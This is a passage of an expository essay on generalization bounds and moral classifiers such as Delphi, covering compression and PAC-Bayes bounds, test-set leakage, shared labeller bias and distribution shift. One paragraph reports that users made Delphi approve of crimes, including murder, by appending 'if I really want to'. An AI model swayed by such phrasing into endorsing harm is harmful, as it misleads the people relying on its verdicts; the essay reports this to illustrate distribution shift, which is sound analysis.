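In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and others made the second omission hard to overlook by showing that ordinary networks can fit training data even when the labels are random. If coin tosses decide the labels, a network may have zero training error, but its expected error on new cases will be 50%. When a bound's margin depends only on the set of possible networks and the number of training cases, the margin is the same for real labels as for random ones. The bound has to hold for random labels, so its margin must be at least 50 percentage points.

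Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues note in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) that some settings of a network's weights fit the training data and get new cases right, while others fit the training data just as well and get new cases wrong. They cite a 2019 paper by Nagarajan and Kolter for the conclusion that *uniform convergence* is impossible across the whole class of such networks. Uniform convergence means that, for all rules in H at once, the sample error is close to the expected error. The agnostic guarantee for finite classes depends on it. A useful bound for a large network therefore has to take into account which network training produced.

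### Weighting the rules in advance

The finite-class proof can be adapted to do this. It divides a total failure probability of δ equally among the rules, but the shares need not be equal. Before seeing any labels, the developer can give each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and then proceed as follows.

1. For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality says that the expected error exceeds the sample error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²).
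2. Give each rule its own margin t(h), chosen so that this probability equals P(h) × δ. Solving for the margin gives t(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2m).
3. Add up the failure probabilities of all the rules. The total is at most δ, because the weights add up to at most 1.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's expected error is at most its sample error plus its own margin, and this includes the rule that training selects. Equal weights of 1/|H| reproduce the earlier bound. Unequal weights narrow the margin for rules that the developer considered likely and widen it for the rest. If the developer chooses the weights badly, the bound still holds but is probably vacuous.

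A *compression bound* sets each network's weight P(h) by the length of its description. The developer fixes a code that writes networks as strings of bits, in which no string is the beginning of another. A network whose string has C bits can then have the weight 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is C × ln 2, or about 0.69C. With 1.7 million independent judgements, a margin of five percentage points requires a description of at most about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes, whereas Delphi's parameters occupy 22 gigabytes. Pretraining can shorten the description. If the base model's parameters were fixed before anyone drew the labelled cases, the description only has to cover the changes that later training made to them.

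*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to a classifier that picks a rule at random, from a distribution Q, each time it receives a case. The weights P form the *prior*, and training turns them into Q, the *posterior*. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average expected error of the rules drawn from Q is at most their average sample error plus

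√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/2m).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), and it measures how far training has moved the distribution. If Q puts all its probability on one rule, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the result is almost the same as before. But if P is spread evenly over all networks and Q evenly over one thousandth of them, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however many networks there are. The bound is therefore tight if many similar networks all perform well, because training then doesn't have to specify the weights exactly.

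### Bounds on predicting the next token

Lotfi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, so that a much shorter list of numbers determined every change to its random starting weights. They then rounded these numbers to a few levels and encoded them compactly. Under the resulting bound, the model picks the wrong next token (a word or part of a word) at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound was vacuous for the same model trained in the normal way. However, compression also made the model often write ungrammatical text.

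Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) later removed much of this handicap in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* by treating individual tokens, rather than whole documents, as data points. There are far more tokens than documents, but each token depends on the ones before it, so the proof uses martingales, a mathematical tool for such sequences. This gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

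Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bounds by accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. In their worked example, the expected loss is at most about 1.8 above a training loss of around 2, while random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. When they increased the training data in proportion to the model's size, the bounds became tighter for larger models, so size alone does not prevent a useful bound. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) also reports bounds below the loss from random guessing, for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B.

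These bounds on next-token loss don't limit how often a model gives the wrong moral verdict, because the loss is an average over all tokens and very few tokens are moral verdicts. If one token in 100,000 is a verdict and the model's loss on those tokens rises by 10, which is a catastrophic failure, the average rises by only 0.0001. The right answer in next-token prediction is also whatever somebody wrote next, which may not be the correct moral verdict, so a model does well by predicting a bigot's opinion in a bigot's blog post.

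The token-level bounds also don't cover a user's new question. They keep the preceding text as it was in the training data and apply only to what would happen if the next token were drawn again. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they bound only this token-by-token gap, and they suggest that bounding the quality of the text a model generates may be more relevant.

### Bounds on classification

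Bounds on classification error are closer to what a moral classifier needs. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They obtained error bounds of 35% and 39% respectively, compared with 50% for random guessing. When they started from random weights instead of a pretrained model, the bounds rose to 72% and 53%, too high to guarantee better performance than guessing. Pretraining therefore made the bounds informative, an effect that a plain count of rules does not capture.

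The task nearest to moral judgement is hate-speech detection. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify online comments as hate speech or not. They searched for a good prompt without changing the model's weights, so each possible prompt is a rule in their bound. A prompt's weight P(h) is the probability that a language model assigns to its wording, given a short introduction to the task. Plain prompts therefore have narrower margins. The value of ln(1/P(h)) is 17.4 for "Is this hate speech?" and 83.3 for a long question that spells out a definition.

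The short prompt had an error of 13.1% on the 160 labelled comments used for training and 11.2% on test comments. Madras and colleagues report that its expected error is at most 46.8% at 90% confidence. The formula they print gives 61% for these inputs, and it gives the reported figure only if one of its terms is halved. However, a tighter form of the same theorem gives about 37%, so a non-vacuous bound does exist. Gemini's size doesn't affect the bound, because Google had fixed the model's weights before the search for a prompt began.

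Bazinet and colleagues found a way to certify a network without compressing it. They train a second, simpler classifier whose error they can bound, and measure how often the two disagree. The large network can be wrong only if the simple one is wrong too or the two give different answers, so

error of the large network ≤ error of the simple classifier + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement requires no labels, which would help with moral classifiers because descriptions of actions are much cheaper to collect than human judgements of them. For a network that sorts photographs into ten classes with a test error of 5.8%, the best new bound was 17.4%, while an older kind of bound, based on the magnitude of the network's weights, exceeded 10^21 percent. The new bounds were below 50% for two models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. However, the 17.4% bound came from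 training the simple classifier on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, so it owes little to compression. With a compressed classifier instead, the bound was 35.1%.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports much tighter bounds for a model closer to Delphi in size, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers first trained a teacher version, without tight limits on how its weights could change, to answer questions in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database querying. They then trained a student version to imitate the teacher by adjusting only a very small set of numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five levels. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. At 95% confidence, its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy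 and higher than the base model's accuracy in all four subjects.

Their training sets ranged from about 440,000 to 2.5 million questions, so a data set the size of the Norm Bank can be enough for a network with billions of parameters. But in the three smaller subjects, the penalty for complexity was 7 to 8 points, which implies that the whole effect of training fitted into less than a kilobyte. A comparable bound for Delphi would apply to a compressed substitute, which might be less accurate. The Norm Bank also contains many rewordings of the same judgement, so it has far fewer than 1.7 million independent cases. It is not known whether moral verdicts would survive such compression as well as database queries did, and Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown the method to work on much larger models.

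### Testing on held-out cases

A developer who only wants to know how often a finished classifier errs has a much simpler option, which is to settle on the classifier and then draw n new labelled cases. Only one rule is now in question, so it can have the full weight of 1, and ln(1/P(h)) is zero. The bound becomes

expected error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

This formula does not include the number of parameters or the training method. Zhu and colleagues derive a similar result for their own models, in which the penalty for a model's complexity disappears if the labelled cases play no part in choosing it.

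In a study by Jiang and colleagues, raters rejected 7.2% of Delphi's answers on 1,000 test cases. With δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(3.0/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, so the expected rejection rate is at most about 11.1%. The margin is wide because the inequality allows for every possible error rate. Bazinet and colleagues describe an exact alternative due to John Langford, which finds the highest error rate at which 72 or fewer errors in 1,000 would still have a probability of at least 5%. That rate is about 8.7%.

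The full Norm Bank test set has 98,627 examples, and at that size even Hoeffding's margin is only 0.4 percentage points. If a version of Delphi trained on 0.1% of the data is wrong on 13.1% of such a test set, its expected error is at most 13.5%. The finite-class formula would require 930 billion training cases for a similar guarantee.

These figures assume the test cases are independent, but many Norm Bank entries are rewordings of others. If the test set consisted of groups of ten near-copies, it would be worth about 9,900 independent cases and the margin would be 1.2 points, which is still small. For a test set this large, duplication therefore matters less than it does for compression bounds.

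A held-out test has three disadvantages compared with the other bounds, though they are minor for a large network. It doesn't show in advance how many training cases a developer should collect, it doesn't explain why the classifier learned anything, and it uses up labelled cases that could have gone into training. Bounds based on training data mainly help explain why learning works, but a developer who needs to certify a particular moral classifier will almost always get a better guarantee from a few thousand fresh cases.

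### Test cases that the model has already seen

The held-out bound fails if the test cases influenced the classifier. If a language model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data may include a published benchmark and its answers. Suppose that a model has memorised 30% of the test cases and makes no errors on those. If its test error is 7.2%, its error on the other cases is 10.3%, which is the better estimate for new questions. A larger test set doesn't help if the same share of it has leaked, because the margin of error then shrinks around 7.2% instead of 10.3%.

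Moral benchmarks are exposed to this risk. Many of them draw on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) notes that language models are trained extensively on Reddit, including this forum. As a precaution, the study used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each dilemma without the forum's characteristic language, then asked the same model three times whether the result seemed to come from the forum. Only about one rewritten post in fourteen went unrecognised all three times. This shows that the source is hard to disguise, but it doesn't measure how much memorisation raises scores, because a model can recognise a forum's style without having memorised its verdict on a particular post.

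*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce overlap with the training data of the models it tests. This is less effective for later models, whose training data may include those posts.

*CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes dilemmas, draws only on websites where GPT-4o scored below 60% on at least one category of trial questions. A low score is some evidence that the model hadn't memorised the answers, but the questions may also have been hard. Choosing sources this way changes the distribution of cases, so the benchmark's error rate no longer estimates the error rate on dilemmas in general.

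Rewriting questions automatically can also damage the labels. In an example from *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025), the original question was whether leaving a clothes iron on in a hotel room and abandoning one's family were each clearly wrong. The language model changed this to a question about the philosophical definition of moral wrongness and supplied an answer that a human expert judged wrong, so a classifier that gave the expert's answer would have been marked incorrect.

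These concerns also apply to recent models' high scores on ETHICS and the Norm Bank, both of which have been public for years. The new human labels that Machidon and colleagues collected for 500 ETHICS items only partly solve the problem. The models can't have memorised the new labels, but they may have memorised the old ones, and the two sets probably agree on most items. This doesn't show that the scores are badly inflated, but the held-out bound applies to them only if someone can rule out leakage.

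### Tuning against the same test set

The developer can also cause leakage. If she tests many versions of a classifier on the same cases and keeps the best one, she has used the test set for training, even if none of the versions had access to the test labels. If she fixed the list of k versions beforehand, the union bound corrects for this by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ).

The correction is larger if she uses each result to decide what to try next, because she could then have produced many more versions, and the bound has to cover them all. If she learns only whether the latest version beat the best one so far, 100 rounds can give at most 2^100 sequences of results, so the bound has to cover about 2^100 versions. The table gives the resulting margins in percentage points, for δ = 5%.

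| How the developer used the test set | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 98,627 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, tested once | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Best of 10 versions listed in advance | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Best of 1,000 versions listed in advance | 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 rounds, each guided by the results so far | 19.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

The last row is a worst case, and ordinary tuning probably does less harm. But a test set of 1,000 cases can't support a precise guarantee after months of adjustments, while one of 100,000 cases can still support one after considerable reuse. The same reasoning applies to tuning on training data. Lotfi and colleagues account for this by adding log₂(N) bits to a network's description whenever they choose among N settings. The 576 combinations of settings listed for their main experiment add only about nine bits.

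Jiang and colleagues used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training Delphi, and they tried only ten combinations of learning rate and batch size. Even if they had compared all ten on the full test set, the margin would have grown only from 0.4 to 0.5 points.

Public benchmarks are harder to assess, because many teams use the same cases and nobody records how many prompts and models they tried. Thomas and colleagues reported each model's score with the best of ten prompt styles. If they chose that style using the same cases they scored the model on, the second row of the table applies to each model. That correction is small, but it covers only the comparisons within a single study, not what the models' developers did with ETHICS beforehand. A developer can avoid both kinds of leakage by commissioning new cases after the classifier is finished, keeping them private and testing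 on them once.

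## Does agreeing with the labels mean being right?

A developer who tests a finished classifier once, on fresh and private cases, gets a sound estimate of how often it disagrees with the labels, but none of the bounds covers whether the labels are right. In the PAC definition, the "correct" rule f is whatever rule produces the labels. If the labellers share a mistake, that mistake is part of f, and a classifier that copies it has zero error on those cases.

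### A systematic mistake behind 95% agreement

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that in parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma people, and that a classifier trained on a crowd's verdicts could inherit those views. As an invented example, suppose that a test set has 10,000 cases, and that in 400 of them somebody turns a Roma family away from a flat or a café. The labellers call all 400 refusals acceptable. Suppose that they are wrong about these and right about the other 9,600 cases. Classifier A disagrees with the labels on 5% of the refusals and 5% of the other cases. Classifier B gives the same verdicts as A on the other cases but calls all 400 refusals unacceptable.

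| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Wrong verdicts on the 400 refusals | 380 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts on the other 9,600 cases | 480 | 480 |
| Share of all verdicts that are wrong | 8.6% | 4.8% |

Anyone who goes by the test score will choose A, although it gives nearly twice as many wrong verdicts. A's 20 correct verdicts on the refusals count as errors on the test, so more training on the same kind of labels will tend to remove those correct verdicts and raise A's score.

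A wrong verdict either departs from the label or copies a wrong label, so

share of wrong verdicts ≤ disagreement with the labels + share of wrong labels.

For classifier A, this gives at most 5% + 4% = 9%. Learning theory bounds the first term. The second term stays the same however many cases the developer collects, and she can't estimate it by comparing the labels with those of other people who make the same mistake.

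Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against one standard that didn't come from crowdworkers, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements overall, but on 6.07% of those about socioeconomic groups, such as poor or homeless people, and on none of those about gender or sexual orientation. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), a preprint about the same system, describes retraining Delphi with crowdworkers' corrections to 78,131 further queries, most of them about social identity. The failure rate for socioeconomic groups fell to 2.02%, but this improvement didn't show up in Delphi's accuracy on the Norm Bank, which stayed the same. Some of the original failures may not have been prejudice. When the statements said that people "should have" a right, the original Delphi failed on only 1.21% of those about socioeconomic groups, so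 it may have treated the wording without "should" as a claim about how the world is.

### Reaching a correct standard through fallible judges

Learning what is right from people who are sometimes wrong requires an assumption about how they go wrong. Zhang and Conitzer (2019) state such an assumption precisely in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*.

1. Some rule c* in a finite class is the correct one.
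2. Each judge follows a rule of her own, an imperfect version of c*. The judges' rules are independent draws from a distribution that depends on c*.
3. Each judge labels random cases from D by her own rule.
4. The learner receives all the answers and must return a rule that meets the usual PAC standard, with error measured against c* instead of the labels.

Unlike an ordinary PAC learner, this one never sees a label that is guaranteed to be correct. To say when it can succeed anyway, Zhang and Conitzer define the distance between two rules as the probability that they disagree on a random case. Their condition is that, for every rival rule c′,

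average distance from c* to a judge's rule ≤ average distance from c′ to a judge's rule − α,

where α is some positive gap. This has to hold whichever rule in the class is the correct one, because the developer doesn't know which it is. The judges may all be some way from the truth, but on average they must be further from every other rule.

If the condition holds, the rule that conflicts with the fewest answers is, with high probability, c*. One answer per person can be enough, because if the learner asks a random judge about a random case, the probability that a rule c conflicts with her answer is the average distance from c to a judge's rule. Each new person's answer is therefore an independent measurement of that distance, and the agnostic formula for finite classes applies with α in place of ε. For 3.5 billion candidate rules, a gap of five percentage points and δ = 5%, about 20,500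 people answering one question each are enough. In effect, the model is agnostic learning with the added assumption that the rule closest to people's answers is correct.

Asking each person more questions can reduce the number of people needed, but generally only down to a minimum. From a million answers by three judges, we could learn those three people's rules very accurately, but all three may be wrong. This limit matters for moral datasets in which a small group of annotators supplies a large share of the labels.

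Identifying c* exactly is demanding because the gap can't be larger than the distance between the two most similar rules in the class. Among conjunctions of 20 features, the rule that requires all 20 differs from the rule "reject everything" on only one of about a million combinations. If all combinations are equally common, the gap is at most one in a million, and the formula gives 51 trillion answers. A developer who would accept a rule close to c* needs the gap only for rivals that differ from c* on more than ε of cases.

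### What happens when most judges share a bias

The condition fails if most judges share a bias. Suppose a prejudiced rule matches the correct one except on the 4% of cases in which somebody turns away a Roma family, and let s be the share of answers to those cases that express the prejudice. The correct rule is then closer to the average judge by 4% × (1 − 2s). If s is 30%, the correct rule is closer by 1.6 percentage points, but if s is 60%, the prejudiced rule is closer by 0.8 points and the condition fails.

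Collecting more answers then makes the result worse. If s is 60%, the chance that most answers about such cases are correct is 17% with ten answers, about 2% with 100, and less than one in 10,000 with 400.

Zhang and Conitzer mention the extreme case in which every judge has the same wrong rule. The labels would then be perfectly consistent, and a learner could fit them without error. The labels alone wouldn't show whether the judges' shared rule was right, so the developer can't use them to check the condition.

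Zhang and Conitzer also analyse a second method, which works out each judge's rule separately and takes a majority vote on every possible case. It requires a randomly chosen judge to be more likely right than wrong on every case. The first method can sometimes reach the right verdict on cases where most judges are wrong, because the rules in the class connect those cases to others. Suppose that another 8% of cases describe turning away families of other backgrounds, and only 5% of answers call this acceptable. If the features don't record ethnicity, every rule must give the same verdict on these refusals as on refusals of Roma families. About 77% of the answers across both groups are "unacceptable", so the learner reaches the right verdict about Roma families too, even though most judges call turning them away acceptable.

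The developer makes the correction because she has decided that ethnicity makes no moral difference here, which she didn't learn from the labels. The correction is also harder to enforce when the classifier reads free text, because a name may reveal a person's ethnicity even if the features leave it out.

A related remedy is to impose a fairness requirement on the learner. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) showed that when training data are biased against one group, the rule with the lowest sample error can be both unfair and less accurate on the true distribution. They proved that requiring equal opportunity recovers the best possible classifier under several models of the bias. Equal opportunity means that the classifier gives a positive verdict to the same share of positively labelled cases in each group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased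 Data?* (2023) extends the result to arbitrary distributions, provided that the best classifier is fair and robust and that the bias meets certain conditions. A developer can't confirm these conditions from the biased labels alone, so she again needs knowledge from elsewhere.

Adding language models to the panel of judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes this to shared training data, model families and evaluation conventions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which studied language inference rather than ethics, found that correlated errors made nine AI judges equivalent to about two independent ones. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judges is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that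 correlation a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

Methods for combining judgements handle random mistakes better than shared ones. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated annotators who consistently scored too high or too low, or who used only part of the scale. The trained combinations of AI judges tolerated some noise, but their performance fell sharply under these distortions. *JABER* (2026) describes a more cautious method. When judges agree, it considers both that the label may be right and that the judges may share a bias, and it updates both possibilities as new judgements arrive. This can expose a bias only if some of the judges don't have it.

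### What disagreement does to the guarantee

People also disagree with one another, and the agnostic bound allows for this by guaranteeing only that the learned rule's error is close to that of the best rule in H, which may itself be poor. Suppose that 10% of cases concern eating meat and that 60% of people call it acceptable. The best rule labels it acceptable, so it disagrees with 40% of the labels on those cases and has an expected error of at least 4% overall. Neither more data nor a richer H can reduce this minimum. The bound also doesn't distinguish a vegetarian's considered objection from an accidental click.

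Developers often use majority labels to reduce disagreement in the labels. With three annotators per case, the majority still calls eating meat unacceptable about 35% of the time, so the minimum error falls only to 3.5%. With 101 annotators, it falls to about 0.2%. A classifier can then score almost 100% on a question that divides people 60 to 40, and the score doesn't show that division.

How a developer combines judgements can also change the resulting rule. In Zhang and Conitzer's example, three judges each label three cases, and each judge's answers fit some conjunction of three features. If the learner looks for the conjunction that conflicts with the fewest individual answers, the single winner is the one that requires only the first feature. If it first takes the majority verdict on each distinct case, four conjunctions tie.

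A classifier can instead predict individual people's verdicts. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) adds a component to a text classifier that learns each annotator's perspective. This preserves disagreement between annotators, but the input must specify whose verdict to predict, and the classifier doesn't generalise well when an application needs one verdict for everybody.

### Is the task itself a mistake?

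Talat and colleagues argue that a system like Delphi is "unsafe at any accuracy". Some of their objections concern the training data, which must be a representative sample of the situations that call for moral judgement. They doubt anyone could say what would make a sample representative. They also object that a line of text is a poor substitute for a situation, citing an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality instead of reading it. Many of the labels aren't moral judgements. Delphi rates drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", which is medical advice, and its "you shouldn't" for a Mormon drinking coffee reflects a religious rule.

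Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is that the average of many verdicts has no moral authority. At best, a trained model reproduces what the people polled would have said at the time. Averaging works for guessing the weight of an ox because the ox has a weight that somebody can check. They consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. They see ethics as a continuing public debate, and note that the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people depended on people dissenting from accepted views. A machine that issues the average verdict gives nobody a way to contest it. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, similarly call Delphi's answers a statistical amalgam of crowdworkers' opinions about verbally similar situations.

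Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, replied in a later version of their preprint that it predicts people's judgements and doesn't prescribe conduct. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions by country since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that concluding everyone should follow the dominant opinion would require a further argument, which they neither offer nor endorse. They also reject the charge that conflicting judgements are useless as a starting point, arguing that scientists and moral philosophers regularly build consistent theories from inconsistent data.

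The reply about inconsistent data is convincing, but the comparison with a survey is less convincing. A survey reports that 70% of respondents disapprove of something, whereas Delphi outputs "it's wrong". Once a developer uses that output to filter posts or choose sentences for a story, as Jiang and colleagues did, the prediction works as a prescription whatever its makers intended. Such predictions can still be useful despite the objection from Talat and colleagues. Knowing how most people would judge an action helps someone drafting a public notice, and a filter has to follow some standard.

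Jiang and colleagues partly accept the criticism in their later work. They argue that principles should correct crowd judgements, and they built a version of Delphi that combines its verdicts with ten moral rules adapted from the philosopher Bernard Gert. This version did 3.7% better than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the public and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. Crowdworkers supplied the labels for both tests, so neither test measures whether the rules corrected any prejudice the crowd shares.

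### Realist and anti-realist readings of the label

Whether a label can be wrong depends partly on what moral judgements are about. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks, which makes a label fallible evidence. Jiang and colleagues describe the realist reading of their method this way, comparing a label to a guess at the number of marbles in a jar. The average of many guesses is a good estimate if people are as likely to guess too high as too low. But if the glass makes the jar look fuller than it is, the average is too high however many people guess. Zhang and Conitzer's condition rules out this kind of distortion.

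Anti-realists deny that such independent facts exist, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that anti-realists could see the labels as material from which people construct a morality. Labels can still be wrong on many anti-realist views. If the right verdict is the one people would reach after reflection and discussion, a crowdworker's quick answer is only evidence of it. Only someone who thinks the current majority view is right by definition can treat agreement with the labels as correctness, and they still have to say which group's majority counts. Delphi's crowdworkers were mostly white, educated Americans, so their answers could at most settle what is right for people like them.

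Zhang and Conitzer leave the question open. They say users of their method needn't believe in a correct rule and may regard it as "merely a useful fiction", as some voting theorists do. The mathematics is the same either way, but even a fictional rule must be defined before anyone can check the condition that the judges' rules lie close to it. It could be defined as the rule closest to the average judge. The condition then holds almost automatically, but a prejudice that most judges share no longer counts as a mistake.

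### Reasonableness and consistency instead of a ground truth

In their 2026 survey of evaluations, Snoswell and colleagues propose giving up the comparison with a ground truth except in extreme cases. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, that different ways of combining their views give different answers, and that nothing determines which is right. The combined view may also be incoherent. Suppose three people consider whether lying is always wrong, whether praising a friend's bad haircut is a lie, and whether it is wrong to praise it. The first answers yes to all three. The second agrees that lying is always wrong but denies that the praise is a lie. The third agrees that it is a lie but denies that lying is always wrong. Both conclude that the praise is fine. Each person is consistent, but the majority holds that lying is always wrong, that the praise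 is a lie, and that it isn't wrong.

Snoswell and colleagues would require machines to be reasonable, as people in a plural society require of one another. A machine's verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should have adequate reasons that actually support them. It should also treat similar situations alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. Of the 69 evaluations they surveyed, 28 measured consistency and 10 measured whether verdicts were reasonable. None checked whether a model's stated reasons were what produced its verdict.

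Researchers have begun to test parts of the reasoning behind models' moral judgements. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores how well models identify morally relevant features, weigh them, attach reasons to them, reach a coherent judgement and notice missing information. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that such tests still use human answers as the standard, and proposes structural conditions that a model's judgements should meet before anyone decides which values it should have.

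Learning theory can handle much of the proposal, because the held-out bound applies to any property that a tester can mark as present or absent in independent cases. To test consistency, the tester can write pairs of cases that differ only in a detail that should make no difference, without knowing the right verdict on any of them. A classifier that treats both members alike in 1,000 random pairs has, at 95% confidence, an inconsistency rate of at most about 0.3% on pairs of that kind. Delphi would have failed some such tests, since it accepted practising the drums at 12:15 p.m. but called it rude at 12:30. Classifier A would also fail on pairs that differ only in whether the family being turned away is Roma, if it condemned turning away the other families.

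But a classifier that approves of turning every family away would pass. To catch it, somebody has to judge that verdict unreasonable. People may agree more readily on which verdicts are unreasonable than on which are best, which would make labels for unreasonable verdicts more reliable. They would still be human judgements, and a prejudice that enough of the judges shared would again go unnoticed.

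## What if the cases met in use are not drawn like the training cases?

Every bound so far assumes i.i.d. sampling, meaning that cases are drawn independently and from the same distribution in training and in use. Moral datasets usually violate independence, which weakens the guarantee to what a smaller sample of independent cases would give. If the distribution changes, there may be no guarantee at all.

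### How many judgements lie behind Delphi's examples

The proof for a finite class works only if the cases are independent. A rule with an error of 5% has almost no chance of classifying all of 500 independent cases correctly. But suppose the 500 cases are 100 independent situations in five wordings each, and the rule gives all five wordings the same verdict. The rule then classifies all 500 correctly with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With 3.5 billion conjunctions to choose from, the union bound on the probability of failure is about 20 million, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1.

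Delphi's training data have this structure because Jiang and colleagues turned each of Social Chemistry's rules of thumb into several items. One rule can produce two yes/no statements and four free-form items: the action alone, the action with its situation, and a question version of each.

The totals from Delphi's makers give two estimates of the number of rules. They produced 478,000 yes/no statements, which at two per rule implies about 239,000 rules. About 1.2 million free-form items came from all sources, and the roughly one million from Social Chemistry imply about 250,000 rules at four items per rule. The same calculation works for ETHICS, which contributed 21,000 items. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ETHICS, describes collecting about 10,000 short scenarios of the kind Delphi's makers used, or about one for every two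 items.

Including the two smaller sources, the Norm Bank appears to contain about 290,000 separate judgements, roughly a sixth of the advertised 1.7 million. The number of distinct situations is lower if several rules describe the same one. At three rules per situation, for example, the 1.5 million Social Chemistry items would come from about 80,000 situations.

Cutting a sample to one-sixth of its size makes any margin that shrinks with the square root of the sample size about 2.4 times as wide. The reduction also changes what Delphi's learning curve shows. A random 0.1% of the items, about 1,700, would nearly all come from different rules, so the full dataset has 1,000 times as many items as that 0.1% but about 170 times as many separate judgements.

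The variants still help somewhat, because they teach the classifier to ignore differences in wording. But new kinds of case can help more than extra items. When Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi only on simple actions such as "speaking", it reached 87.1% accuracy. It reached 89.7% when they used a training set one-seventh the size that also included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library".

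Developers can make the bound valid for related cases by counting groups of them instead of single cases. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent quantities between 0 and 1, including the share of errors in each group. Many ETHICS items come in groups. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the lift and either holds the door or presses the button to close it. Hendrycks and colleagues had workers write these near-copies to expose classifiers that rely on superficial cues. For questions about justice, they count a model as correct only if it gets all the related examples right. The 2,704 justice cases in the ordinary test set form 676 groups of four, so the margin at 95% confidence is 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for 2,704 independent cases.

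All variants of a situation also have to go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the classifier may achieve a low test error just by recognising reworded training cases.

### Cases that the training data lack

The *invariance assumption* is the requirement that the distribution stay the same between training and use. Servedio illustrates it with an animal that has learned which savannah plants are good to eat and then moves to a rain forest, where its knowledge may be useless.

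Delphi received inputs from a different distribution as soon as its makers put a demonstration online in 2021. *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, reports that visitors could make Delphi approve of many crimes, including murder, by adding "if I really want to". Adding "without apologizing" made it call harmless acts rude, such as sitting in a chair or standing perfectly still. These results are compatible with Delphi's 92.8% agreement on the Norm Bank. People seldom describe sitting in a chair without apologising unless they are testing a model, and the 92.8% figure covers only cases drawn from the Norm Bank.

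Dataset builders also create a shift when they remove difficult cases. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded disputed scenarios and told writers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They included longer Reddit posts only if at least 100 people had voted and at least 95% of them agreed. This gives cleaner labels, but users don't filter their questions this way, and a hospital chatbot may well be asked about mercy killing.

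### When no case becomes more than C times likelier

A guarantee can survive a limited shift. Let D be the training distribution and D′ the distribution in use, and suppose that correct labels are the same in both, an assumption known as *covariate shift*. Suppose also that no set of cases is more than C times as probable under D′ as under D. The cases that the classifier gets wrong are one such set, and its probability is the expected error. So

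expected error under D′ ≤ C × expected error under D.

If Delphi's error on the Norm Bank is 7.2% and C is 2, its error in use is at most 14.4%. Once C reaches 14, the bound exceeds 100% and is vacuous. A classifier with an error of 0.1% would be wrong on at most 5% of cases in use even if C were 50.

Suppose 1% of the cases on a public website are medical, and a hospital then adopts the classifier for a service where 60% are medical. Medical cases are 60 times as common in the hospital's service, so C is at least 60. A classifier that is wrong on every medical case and right on everything else has an error of 1% on the website and 60% in the hospital, so the bound can't be improved without more information.

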